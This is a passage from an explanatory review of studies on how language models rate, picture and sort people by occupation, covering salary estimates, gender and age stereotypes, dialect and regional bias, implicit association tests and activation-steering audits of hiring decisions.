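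A revised version repeated the test on 11 models, most of them newer, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. AI appeared in 98.5 per cent of the lists about study and 61 per cent of those about careers. When it appeared in a career list, it usually ranked first or second.

These recommendations may be good advice. Demand for AI skills has grown quickly, and if AI is one of the five best fields to study, a model should name it every time. In the January version, Trabelsi and colleagues argued that such uniform answers show a rigid default rather than a real assessment of the options. They had a better case for investments, where proprietary models recommended AI in 70 per cent of answers although the International Monetary Fund was much more cautious. But we should expect uniform answers when the prompts paraphrase a few questions and contain nothing about the person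 asking. In the revised version, Trabelsi and colleagues accept that nobody has an authoritative list of what to recommend, and they call the result "prominence" instead of bias. A stronger test would describe particular students, including some with no interest in computing, and count how often the models still suggest AI.

### Overestimated pay for AI jobs

Pay is a better test because there is a correct answer. For the January version, Trabelsi and colleagues took 2,000 job titles from American applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled workers from abroad. Half the titles were AI jobs and half were comparable jobs outside AI. They had 14 of the models estimate the salaries, and calculated

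error = 100 × (estimated pay − recorded pay) / recorded pay

bias = average error for AI jobs − average error for comparable non-AI jobs

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI job has a recorded salary of $150,000 and a model estimates $165,000, while a similar job outside AI has a recorded salary of $120,000 and the model estimates $123,600. The model overestimates the first salary by 10 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, so its bias towards AI is seven percentage points. The AI job's higher salary does not count as bias, because each error is a percentage of that job's recorded salary. Good prospects may justify recommending AI jobs, but not overestimating their salaries, since the recorded salary should already include any extra pay that AI workers receive.

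In an earlier version of the paper, models overestimated pay for AI jobs more than for other jobs, by 10.3 percentage points for proprietary models and 4.2 for open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The revised version matched AI jobs with others that had the same occupation code, state, industry, year and official wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent for the others, a bias of 7.5 points. All 11 models were biased in the same direction, by between 4.6 and 18.9 points. But the four proprietary models were no longer more biased on average, at 7.0 points compared with 7.8 for the seven open-weight ones.

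The revised version also isolated the effect of the job title by swapping the titles within 495 pairs of matched jobs and keeping all other details the same. The models exaggerated a real difference in pay. An AI title raised their salary estimates by 10.2 per cent on average, whereas the recorded salaries of the AI jobs were only 2.7 per cent higher.

How far they exaggerated it depends on the recorded pay. The revised version describes this as the prevailing wage, which under American visa rules is the going rate for an occupation in an area, not necessarily what the employer will pay. If employers pay AI specialists more than the going rate, part of the apparent error is real pay that the benchmark omits. Comparing the estimates with the salaries employers actually offer would settle this.

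Another test in the revised version avoids the problem by using a simple count. Given the previous year's number, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials American colleges had awarded in AI and in neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were about 28 per cent higher for AI programmes than for matched computing programmes. This makes it less likely that the models are just optimistic about technology in general, though it is not direct evidence about pay.

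None of these models could search the web, but many chatbots now can. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) reports that Americans sent ChatGPT nearly three million messages a day about pay in January and February 2026. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.4 for the national average wage in each occupation and told it to use an official source. The answers were off by an average of 0.1 per cent.

Looking up official averages may not remove the bias towards AI titles. The matched jobs in the revised study shared an occupation code, so they would have the same official average, and the model would still have to judge how much more the AI job pays. OpenAI did not test pay at particular employers or levels of experience, which people often want to know. A chatbot that searches is probably reliable for comparing whole occupations, but less so for comparing job titles within one.

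### Do other models misrate the same jobs?

The British study's list of misrated occupations covers only GPT-4's ratings. The leaning towards AI appeared in every model that Trabelsi and colleagues tested, so some errors are probably widespread, but others may occur in only one model.

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score how exposed identical tasks are to AI. The average score differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement fell as low as 57 per cent. Estimates of the effects on American counties changed from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model's scores were used. Models may have less human opinion to draw on when they judge exposure to AI than when they judge prestige, but their disagreement is still a reason not to assume that a newer chatbot underrates lifeguards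 as GPT-4 did.

The experiment with butchers, firefighters and construction workers in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* also found differences between models. In the butcher version, a man and a woman had each carved up a pig, and an onlooker said the man was more likely to be a butcher. People and models judged the onlooker by rating this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The table gives the average ratings, where lower means harsher.

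| | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butcher | 3.48 | 1.06 | 2.85 |
| Construction worker | 3.82 | 1.54 | 3.58 |
| Firefighter | 3.54 | 2.39 | 2.50 |

The occupation made no significant difference to people's answers overall, although the gap between the butcher and the construction worker was significant when tested separately. That gap was only 0.3 points, whereas the largest gap between two occupations was 1.3 points for Claude and 1.1 for GPT-4o. The models' stronger reaction to the occupation therefore does not only reflect how little their answers varied. Claude was harshest about the butcher and mildest about the firefighter, while GPT-4o was harshest about the firefighter and mildest about the construction worker.

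The experiment is better evidence that models apply inconsistent standards to remarks about different occupations than that they misjudge the occupations' standing. It does not show that Claude rates butchers' standing too low. Before rating the onlooker, each model had said whether it agreed that the man was more likely to do the job, and each judged the onlooker most mildly for the occupation where it had agreed most often. Claude agreed in 61 per cent of the firefighter trials and almost never in the others. GPT-4o agreed in 44 per cent of the construction trials, 4 per cent of the butcher trials and none of the firefighter trials.

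Models may also underrepresent an occupation without rating it low. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers made up only 1.7 per cent of the occupations that models gave to invented characters, compared with 40.2 per cent of the world's workers. A rating study cannot detect this gap, because the researcher supplies every job title. However, fiction and casual examples need not match the workforce.

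## Whom models picture in each occupation

A model can rank jobs much as the public does and still associate each one with a particular kind of person. An occupational stereotype is a belief about what kind of person does a job or is suited to it. Researchers look for stereotypes in a model's answers either by leaving out a detail about a worker, such as their sex, and seeing how the model fills it in, or by supplying the detail and seeing what else in the answer changes.

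### Pronouns

The simplest test is to have a model identify whom a pronoun refers to. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work by Kotek, Dockum and Sun: "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late." Either person could have been late, so a model that usually picks the nurse for "she" and the doctor for "he" must be relying on the job. According to *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026), Kotek and colleagues found in 2023 that models often did this and then rationalised their choice.

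Other pronoun tests have a right answer. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes WinoBias as a benchmark for earlier language software. It uses parallel sentences that vary the pronoun and the occupations. In one, a CEO discusses with a writer how "she" would like the story to be written. The right answer is the CEO, so a model that picks the writer has followed the stereotype rather than the meaning. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives examples in which models got such sentences right until the researchers added mistakes typical of language learners. The models then usually switched to the stereotyped job, though the same mistakes didn't lead to wrong answers when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In one model's explanation, "she" had to be whoever works harder, "which in this context is the cleaner". These are selected cases, so we can't tell from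 them how often this happens.

Researchers can also check which pronoun a model is most likely to use for a worker. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the results for ten open models. For accountants, architects and chefs, eight favoured "he", one "they" and one "she". But the model that favoured "she" switched to "he" for carpenters, and two of those that favoured "he" switched to "she" for cashiers. We therefore can't infer much about a model's stereotypes from its usual pronoun. As with prestige ratings, we have to look separately at how often a model pictures women overall (the level) and for which jobs it does so most (the ordering).

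*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models on 40 occupations with a high share of women and 40 with a low one. Almost all of the models used "she" more often for the first group and "he" more often for the second. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in over 45 per cent of their answers about the first group and "he" in under 4 per cent.

### Stories about workers

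Models may answer pronoun puzzles more carefully than ordinary requests because the puzzles look like tests. Chen and colleagues therefore asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story whose main character "is a [occupation]" and to give the character's full name. They did this 75 times for each of 106 occupations and used software to infer the character's sex from the name. The software agreed with their own labels in 98.8 per cent of the 3,000 stories they checked.

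The models wrote mostly about women. The characters were at least 80 per cent female in 35 occupations and at least 80 per cent male in only five. The models' average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below that in US employment figures. The predominance of women is recent, as 82 per cent of stories by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, had a male lead.

The ordering of the jobs remained conventional. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by the share of men in each model's stories, then compared this ranking with the workforce and with people's ratings of how male each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of occupations:

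tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For GPT-4o mini, tau was 0.67 with the stereotype ratings and 0.59 with the workforce. If we ignore ties, its ranking matched the stereotype ratings on about 84 per cent of pairs and the workforce on about 80 per cent. All ten models' rankings were closer to the stereotype ratings than to the workforce.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect beliefs about jobs more than the actual workforce. However, the difference is small, and the comparison slightly favours their conclusion because the employment figures combine some jobs that the stereotype study rated separately, such as writers and authors. Combining jobs makes the workforce ranking less precise, which would lower its agreement with any model. It is safer to conclude that the models' ordering resembles both the stereotype ranking and the workforce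 ranking.

A model can raise the share of women among its characters in every job without changing how the jobs rank by that share. If it tripled the odds that a character is a woman, whatever the job, a share of 10 per cent would rise to 25, 50 per cent to 75, and 90 per cent to 96.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of its training. They asked it for short accounts of people in 15 occupations, giving each person's job and education but not their sex. The odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high in the finished model as after pretraining, but the earlier version's stereotypes persisted. Women were over-represented compared with the 2025 US workforce, except in the most heavily male jobs. Gadhia and colleagues also cite Timoleon, who found a similar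 excess of women when comparing several models with Swiss employment figures.

Models do not favour female characters in every kind of story. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined 23,800 animal stories written by six models and found a female main character in 2.2 per cent and a male one in about 41 per cent. In the rest, the models used "it" or avoided gender. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65 per cent of its stories, compared with 40 per cent in similar stories written by people. The excess of women may therefore be specific to human characters, or even to requests that mention a job.

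Broad job titles can also hide stereotypes. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit set in India, models invented names for people in various occupations. Few of the orthopaedic surgeons had women's names, but most of the obstetricians and gynaecologists did. A test that asked only about "doctors" might have found a balance of men's and women's names. A test of gender alone would also have missed that the models gave too few people surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the groups that Indian law recognises as historically disadvantaged.

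### CVs for named people

Researchers can also give a model a name and a job and see what career history it invents, instead of asking it to invent a worker. The best-known study to do this is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers told the model that a named person was applying for a certain job in the United States and asked it for a "detailed and concise resume" with a date of birth, graduation date, years of relevant experience and list of skills.

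In June 2024, researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 20 CVs for each of 32 names in each of 54 occupations, or 34,560 in all. They matched the 16 women's names and 16 men's names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, so that the women's names would not sound younger. On average, the women in the CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and sex itself, the women were still 1.3 years younger.

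Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT score each CV from 1 to 100 for quality and fit with the job. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, a difference of 1.2 points over thirty years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. These differences are small, but most scores were in the nineties, where a point or two could change who makes a shortlist.

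Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* stresses that older men got the highest ratings even when the CVs were based on the same initial information. But that information was only a name and a job title, and ChatGPT invented the rest. If it wrote better careers for older men, the scores may partly reflect differences in the CVs' content. Researchers need matched CVs, like those used in studies of hiring bias, to find out whether ChatGPT would score identical careers differently depending on the person's age and gender.

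### Are women shown as too young?

The CVs were one part of a larger study in which Guilbeault and colleagues analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men on every platform. For 657,035 of the Google images, people judged each face's age in seven bands, such as 25–34 and 35–54. They rated women 0.37 of a band younger than men in ordinary searches such as "doctor", and 0.29 younger when the search specified a sex. The pattern also appeared among celebrities whose birth dates are public, so misjudged ages can't explain all of it. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men in photographs on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

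Nine language models showed the same association. In GPT-2 Large, the main model studied, the researchers measured how strongly 3,495 jobs and social roles were linked to men rather than women and to old age rather than youth. Those linked more strongly to men also tended to be linked more strongly to old age (a correlation of 0.87). This analysis used the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Most of the nine models are much older and simpler than current chatbots, though GPT-4 showed the pattern too.

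US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Jobs with a higher share of women don't have younger workers either (the correlation was −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023, neither significantly different from zero). Because the census figures don't give the ages of women and men within each occupation, Guilbeault and colleagues could compare the images with census data only for five broad industries. In sales, services and production, Google's images showed men as older, although women were older in every census year. In management, the images showed a larger age gap than the census did.

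The missing data matter most for high-status jobs. If women entered surgery in large numbers only recently, female surgeons would be younger than male surgeons on average, even with no age gap across the workforce, and an image search that showed this would be accurate. The comparison of industries makes it unlikely that such differences explain the whole pattern, but we cannot use it to estimate how far images understate women's ages in any one profession.

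Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the age gap is greatest in occupations with high status and pay. The correlations are very weak: 0.08 with people's ratings of status, 0.11 with an established prestige measure, 0.11 with earnings, and 0.04 with the pay gap between men and women. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1 per cent of the variation, so knowing a job's status barely helps predict its age gap. These figures also come from Google's images, so they are not evidence that ChatGPT makes women especially young in high-status jobs.

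### An experiment with image searches

Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether such pictures affect people in an experiment that 459 Americans completed in November 2023. Participants in the image group searched Google Images for each of 22 occupations, uploaded a picture, noted the sex of the person in it and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating ages for the same occupations.

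| Comparison | Difference in estimated age |
|---|---|
| Uploaded a woman rather than a man | −5.46 years |
| Uploaded a woman, against control group | −1.75 years |
| Uploaded a man, against control group | +0.64 years |
| Control group: job seen as female rather than male | −2.15 years |
| Extra gap in the image group | −0.84 years |

The first figure is the largest but the weakest evidence that images change beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned people to search for images of jobs or of apples, but participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women may have picked a young woman and given a low age without the picture changing their belief. The last figure accounts for this better. People in the control group already gave lower ages to jobs they associated with women, and searching for images of jobs widened that gap by 0.84 years. However,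 this still compares the sex of the person in a chosen picture with a belief about who usually does the job, which are slightly different things.

The control group also gave the ideal age for a new recruit. The more they associated a job with men, the older their ideal recruit, with a correlation of 0.58 across the occupations. This suggests that ideas about age and sex could matter in hiring, but these participants had seen no pictures of workers, so the search did not cause the correlation. The experiment supports the claim that looking at pictures of workers can shift estimates of their age by about a year, but it did not involve a chatbot.

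### Sorting people into jobs

A more direct test presents the model with a person from a certain group and asks what job they do. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues did this without naming the group. They took posts in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and paired many of them with versions in standard American English. One post began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt about the person who said it and measured how strongly the model linked that person to each occupation.

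Hofmann and colleagues found that twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Cooks, soldiers and guards were among the occupations most associated with the dialect, and psychologists, professors and economists were among the least. The strength of the association accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. Singers and comedians were also strongly associated with the dialect, so the models reflected a particular stereotype about African Americans as well as a ranking by status. On average, the models were less likely to link speakers of the dialect to any job at all. All twelve models are now old, so these results are a baseline for testing newer ones.

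A study from July 2026 found strong sorting by region in recent models. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, told six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, about two adults who differed only in which of China's 34 provinces and regions they came from. The prompt then asked "which person is more likely to work as a" cleaner, nurse, lawyer or other worker, and the model had to choose. Di and colleagues compared every pair of regions in both orders and calculated

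score = times the model chose the region / 66 comparisons

A region that the model chose half the time scores 0.5. The table gives the average over the six models for four regions.

| | Low-prestige jobs | Middle-prestige jobs | High-prestige jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Guangdong | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Henan | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Tibet | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The models almost always chose the person from Henan, a populous inland province, as the construction worker or courier, and the person from Beijing as the professor or physician. Their scores for work were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.85 between models.

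Scores this extreme can result from very small estimated differences between groups, because the prompt forces a choice. A model that estimated that 5.1 per cent of people from one region were cleaners and 5.0 per cent of those from another would have to choose the first every time. A better prompt would let the model answer that there is little or no difference, or ask for the percentages.

The models rarely chose the Tibetan for any job, even though both people in a pair might be equally likely to work. Their choices may instead reflect where most cleaners or lawyers come from, which favours regions with many people. Henan has 44 million broadband subscriptions and Tibet 1.6 million. Di and colleagues found that scores for work, averaged over all three levels of prestige, had a correlation of 0.76 with a region's total economic output but only 0.51 with its income per person. This is consistent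 with an effect of population, although averaging the three levels also hides any tendency to give rich regions the best jobs and poor regions the worst. Comparing regions of similar population would help to separate that tendency from the effect of population.

### Which benchmark?

How to judge these results depends on the benchmark. This example uses invented percentages of women for two jobs, one done mostly by men and the other mostly by women.

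| Percentage of women | Mostly male job | Mostly female job |
|---|---|---|
| In the workforce | 20 | 80 |
| In the public's opinion | 10 | 90 |
| In the model's stories | 40 | 95 |

The model shows too many women in both jobs compared with the workforce, by 20 points in the first and 15 in the second. If the standard is parity, with women as half the characters, it shows 10 points too few in the first job and 45 too many in the second. Compared with public belief, it shows too many women in the first job and nearly the right share in the second. A school that wants girls to consider the first job may welcome the model's stories, but one that wants boys to consider the second has reason to object to them.

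Auditors who use employment statistics need figures from the relevant country, because American figures may not fit Switzerland or India. For stories and teaching materials, gender parity is a reasonable aim, but auditors should check it job by job, because a model could portray equal numbers of men and women overall while making every engineer a man and every nurse a woman.

Di and colleagues asked models who is "more likely" to do a job. This is a factual question, so the obvious benchmark is the share of people from each region who do that job. They compared the models' answers with regional output, income and broadband use, but not with employment by occupation. Their results therefore show that the models match people to jobs by region, but not whether the models exaggerate real differences. If a person's origin should not affect how we judge them, this matching is a bias even if it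 is statistically accurate.

In ChatGPT's CVs, women are on average 1.6 years younger than men. American women and men at work are about the same age, so this gap matches neither the workforce nor parity. It fits public belief better, since people in the control group also gave lower ages to the jobs they associated with women.

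## Stereotypes that do not show in a model's answers

Models often show stereotypes when they invent a worker, but much less often when asked directly about a group. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Yet in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) told it that a young married couple, Julia and Ben, were running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and it tended to give Ben the management workshop.

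GPT-4 also did well on standard tests of bias. One test includes questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly answered 98 per cent of these questions by replying that there wasn't enough information.

A model can pass such tests and still link men with management because it learns the link separately from how to reject sexist statements. It picks up the link from its pretraining text. Alignment training probably teaches it to reject sexist statements, and for that it only has to recognise them as sexist. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 was given the sentence "X are nurses as Y are surgeons" to complete. It tended to make the nurses women and the surgeons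 men, and then labelled such sentences wrong.

An indirect test gives the model a task in which an association can affect the result without anyone asking for an opinion.

### Pairing words

In their main test, Bai and colleagues gave models a list of words in random order and told them to write one of two other words after each. One list contained fourteen school and university subjects, and the choice was between "boy" and "girl". The table shows one of GPT-4's replies.

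| | "Boy" | "Girl" |
|---|---|---|
| Sciences | physics, astronomy, engineering, maths, geology | biology, chemistry |
| Humanities and arts | philosophy, history | English, humanities, music, arts, literature |

The score is

share of sciences paired with "boy" + share of humanities paired with "girl" − 1

which here is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The highest possible score is 1, and a model that reversed the stereotype completely would score −1. A model that wrote "boy" after every subject would score 0, so the score measures only whether the model treats the two kinds of subject differently.

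In spring 2024, Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found a significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The strongest associations involved race, while those linking men with careers, science and power were moderate.

These scores show that the models have learned the stereotypes, but not that they would apply them to a real person. The prompt contains no information about any particular boy or girl and does not offer "neither" as an answer. A person who had to fill in the same list might well put "boy" after "physics" without believing that girls are worse at it. A forced choice can also turn a slight association into a consistent answer, as with the choices between Chinese regions.

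Larger models tended to score higher, as we would expect if the test partly measures knowledge. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found the same with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. These models paired words from Straattaal, a multiethnic variety of Dutch, with names typical of people with a migration background. Some of these pairings may reflect correct information about who speaks it. Bai and colleagues don't think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, since a model with no information about stereotypes could not recognise one.

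The score also depends on whether the model reasons (writes out intermediate steps) before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with fifteen of the stereotypes. The table gives the average scores.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
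| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large drops, Claude's is better evidence of the effect of reasoning, because the OpenAI figures come from two different models, which may differ in other ways. The link between men and careers was among those that reasoning weakened most. Reasoning did not have this effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative associations of the word "cause", which often appears near words like "damage" and "illness". So the models that improved were probably detecting social stereotypes and correcting for them, rather than relying less on associations in general.

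### From word pairs to decisions

Bai and colleagues used questions like the one about Julia and Ben's workshops to test whether word associations predict decisions. They had GPT-4 associate the words and make the decision in a single prompt. A one-point increase in its association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent.

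Some of this correlation may come from the experiment's design. GPT-4 still had its word pairs in context when it made the decision, and both tasks covered the same topics, so it may have stayed consistent with what it had written. Researchers could test this by running the tasks in separate conversations and checking whether the stereotypes with the highest association scores still produce the most biased decisions.

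In another of these tests, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for a job as an executive and the other as a secretary. It tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. But the profiles, like ChatGPT's invented CVs, may have differed in ways that made the recommendation look reasonable. Real applicants' CVs might not differ in those ways.

GPT-4 was much less biased when asked about one person at a time than when it had to assign one subject to a man and another to a woman. When asked whether a female student should study science, it answered yes in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 100 per cent for the humanities.

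### Counting a model's reasoning

In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026), a psychologist at Rutgers University, objects that earlier research on bias looked only at a model's final output. Lee and Lai measured how much reasoning a model does before it answers. *When AI Hesitates* presented their study to a general audience in November 2026, after *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published it.

Lee and Lai based their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. People are usually faster when men's names share a key with career words than with family words. Psychologists have traditionally interpreted the delay as a sign of an automatic association. Lee and Lai counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's reasoning instead of measuring a delay.

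Each prompt in their career test listed eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words and eight family words. It gave the model a rule, either to "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family" or to do the reverse, and asked for the category of one name, such as Steve. Lee and Lai did this for all 16 names with 20 wordings of the question. They ran ten such tests on five models. Two of the tests were about men and women in maths or science, and others were about race, age or illness. The table gives the average number of tokens in the career test, from the September 2025 preprint. The last column is the difference divided by the standard deviation.

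| | Stereotyped rule | Reversed rule | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 69.8 | 98.6 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 177.3 | 209.0 | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.6 | 108.4 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 175.1 | 180.7 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 280.3 | 213.2 | −0.64 |

Four of the models wrote more when the rule reversed the stereotype. The increase was 41 per cent for o3-mini and 3 per cent for Qwen. Across all ten tests, o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens on average for the reversed rule.

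The models were following a rule, not judging anyone's suitability for a career. All four also showed a larger standardised difference in a harmless test, whose reversed rule linked flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, than in the career test. Qwen's was 1.45 for flowers and insects, compared with 0.20 for careers. Extra reasoning therefore seems to be a general response to rules that conflict with familiar associations. In the career test, it is good evidence that the models have learned to associate careers with men, but weak evidence that they would rate a woman's application lower.

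In the tests on careers, maths and science, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when the rule matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai suggest that its safety training was responsible, but the cause remains unknown. Claude named the Implicit Association Test in about 16 per cent of its reasoning texts and discussed bias far more than the other models did. However, it named the test more often under the reversed rule, when it wrote less, so recognising the test doesn't by itself explain the pattern. Refusals don't explain it either, because Lee and Lai excluded them and Claude refused only nine times in the career test.

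The human test has a similar problem. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports on an analysis of 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics, which found that people's scores depend more on how much they slow down to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. A model's long reasoning could likewise reflect caution about a sensitive subject. An auditor can't distinguish caution from association by token count alone, so Claude's negative score is not enough to show that it associates careers with women.

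### Finding an association inside the model

Fuentes and Mueller looked for hidden associations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This requires access to the model's internals, so they used three small open-weight models: Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and Meta's Llama-3-8B.

Fuentes and Mueller first wrote two sets of sentences that did not mention a profession. The expert set included "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice set included "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. For each sentence, the researchers took the activations at one layer and averaged them over the sentence's tokens, which gave them a vector, or ordered list of numbers. They then calculated

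expertise vector **e** = average of the expert vectors − average of the novice vectors

This vector gives the direction in which the model's activations change between novices and experts. To score a new prompt, they took the activations **h** at its last token and measured how far these extend in that direction, which mathematicians call a projection:

expertise score = (**h** · **e**) / length of **e**

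This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, whereas real ones contain thousands. If the expert average is (5, 2) and the novice average is (1, −1), **e** is (4, 3) and its length is 5. A prompt with activations (2, 4) scores (2 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 5, or 4.0. A prompt with activations (3, 4) scores 4.8, so the model represents the second user as more of an expert.

Fuentes and Mueller then checked whether the score responds to real expertise. They added a line stating the user's profession, such as "For reference, I'm a developer", to 100 work questions from each of 20 occupations. In nearly all occupations, scores were higher when the user's profession matched the question.

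### Steering the model's decisions

A score can track expertise without having any effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Fuentes and Mueller used steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running and observing how its output changes. They added a multiple of the expertise vector:

new **h** = **h** + α**e**

A positive α moves the activations towards "expert" and a negative one towards "novice". The models' answers to work questions generally became more complex with a positive α and simpler with a negative one.

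The researchers also had the models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job. They tested each of 111 CVs under four different names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The table shows the percentage of candidates each model hired.

| | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

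Changing the activations along this vector can clearly change hiring decisions, although steering Gemma-2-9B up had no effect. But with α at 5, the researchers added five times the difference between the average expert and the average novice, and they used an α of −10 to steer Gemma-2-9B down. A candidate's name is unlikely to move the activations nearly as far.

The vector may also represent something broader than expertise. When Fuentes and Mueller made vectors for leadership, collaboration and other qualities, most pointed in similar directions. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired, so the score does not predict that model's ordinary decisions well.

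### Do the scores differ between groups?

The evidence that a person's group changes the expertise score is much weaker than the evidence that steering changes decisions. When users mentioned only their group, Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian ones. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and considerably lower ones to white men. These differences do not fit a single hidden stereotype, and some contradict the usual one.

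The average differences may not even be real. The paper's main text emphasises hidden bias by race and gender, but the caption of the figure showing these scores reports no significant differences for either. The hiring results are also inconsistent. The main text concludes that internal signals differ between groups, but an appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores or hiring rates. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the average scores of the four groups of candidates ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07.

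Fuentes and Mueller do find larger gaps in particular occupations. These could be important, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average. But with 20 occupations, three models and several pairs of groups, some large gaps will appear by chance, so another study would need to find the same gaps.

The most consistent difference was by income, and it was visible in the answers. Models generally gave simpler answers to users who said they had a low income than to those who said they had a high one.

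### When a hidden association matters

A hidden association matters in practice when it changes an output that someone acts on. This is more likely when the model compares people, since GPT-4 was more biased when choosing between two people than when judging one. An employer who has a model rank applicants therefore takes a greater risk than one who has it check each applicant against the job's requirements. Applications with little detail may also be riskier, since stating a relevant occupation reduced the differences between groups in two of the models Fuentes and Mueller tested, though it often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

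A model's bias can also depend on its settings. A model that passed an audit with reasoning on may become more biased if an employer turns reasoning off to save money. Auditors should test the model with the settings the employer will use.

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating neutral-looking answers as proof that a model is unbiased. The warning is sensible, but the claim that a model has a harmful hidden bias can be tested only if some possible result would count as evidence against it.

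An auditor could use steering to get such a result. The auditor would give a model realistic CVs that differ only in the candidate's group, and record both the expertise score and the decision for each. Suppose a woman's CV scores 4.0 and the same CV with a man's name scores 4.8. The auditor would then raise the woman's score to 4.8, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and have the model decide again. If this closed a gap in hiring rates, the association would be at least partly responsible for the gap, and editing the activations might correct it. If neither the change of name nor the change of score affected decisions, the association would not matter for that task.

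The test has to be large enough to detect any gap the auditor would consider unacceptable. In Fuentes and Mueller's study, Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate for each group had a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so a gap of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. Reducing that margin to one point would take roughly 9,500 CVs instead of 111. Fewer would be enough if the auditor compared the decisions on the same CV under different names and counted how often the name alone changed a yes to a no.

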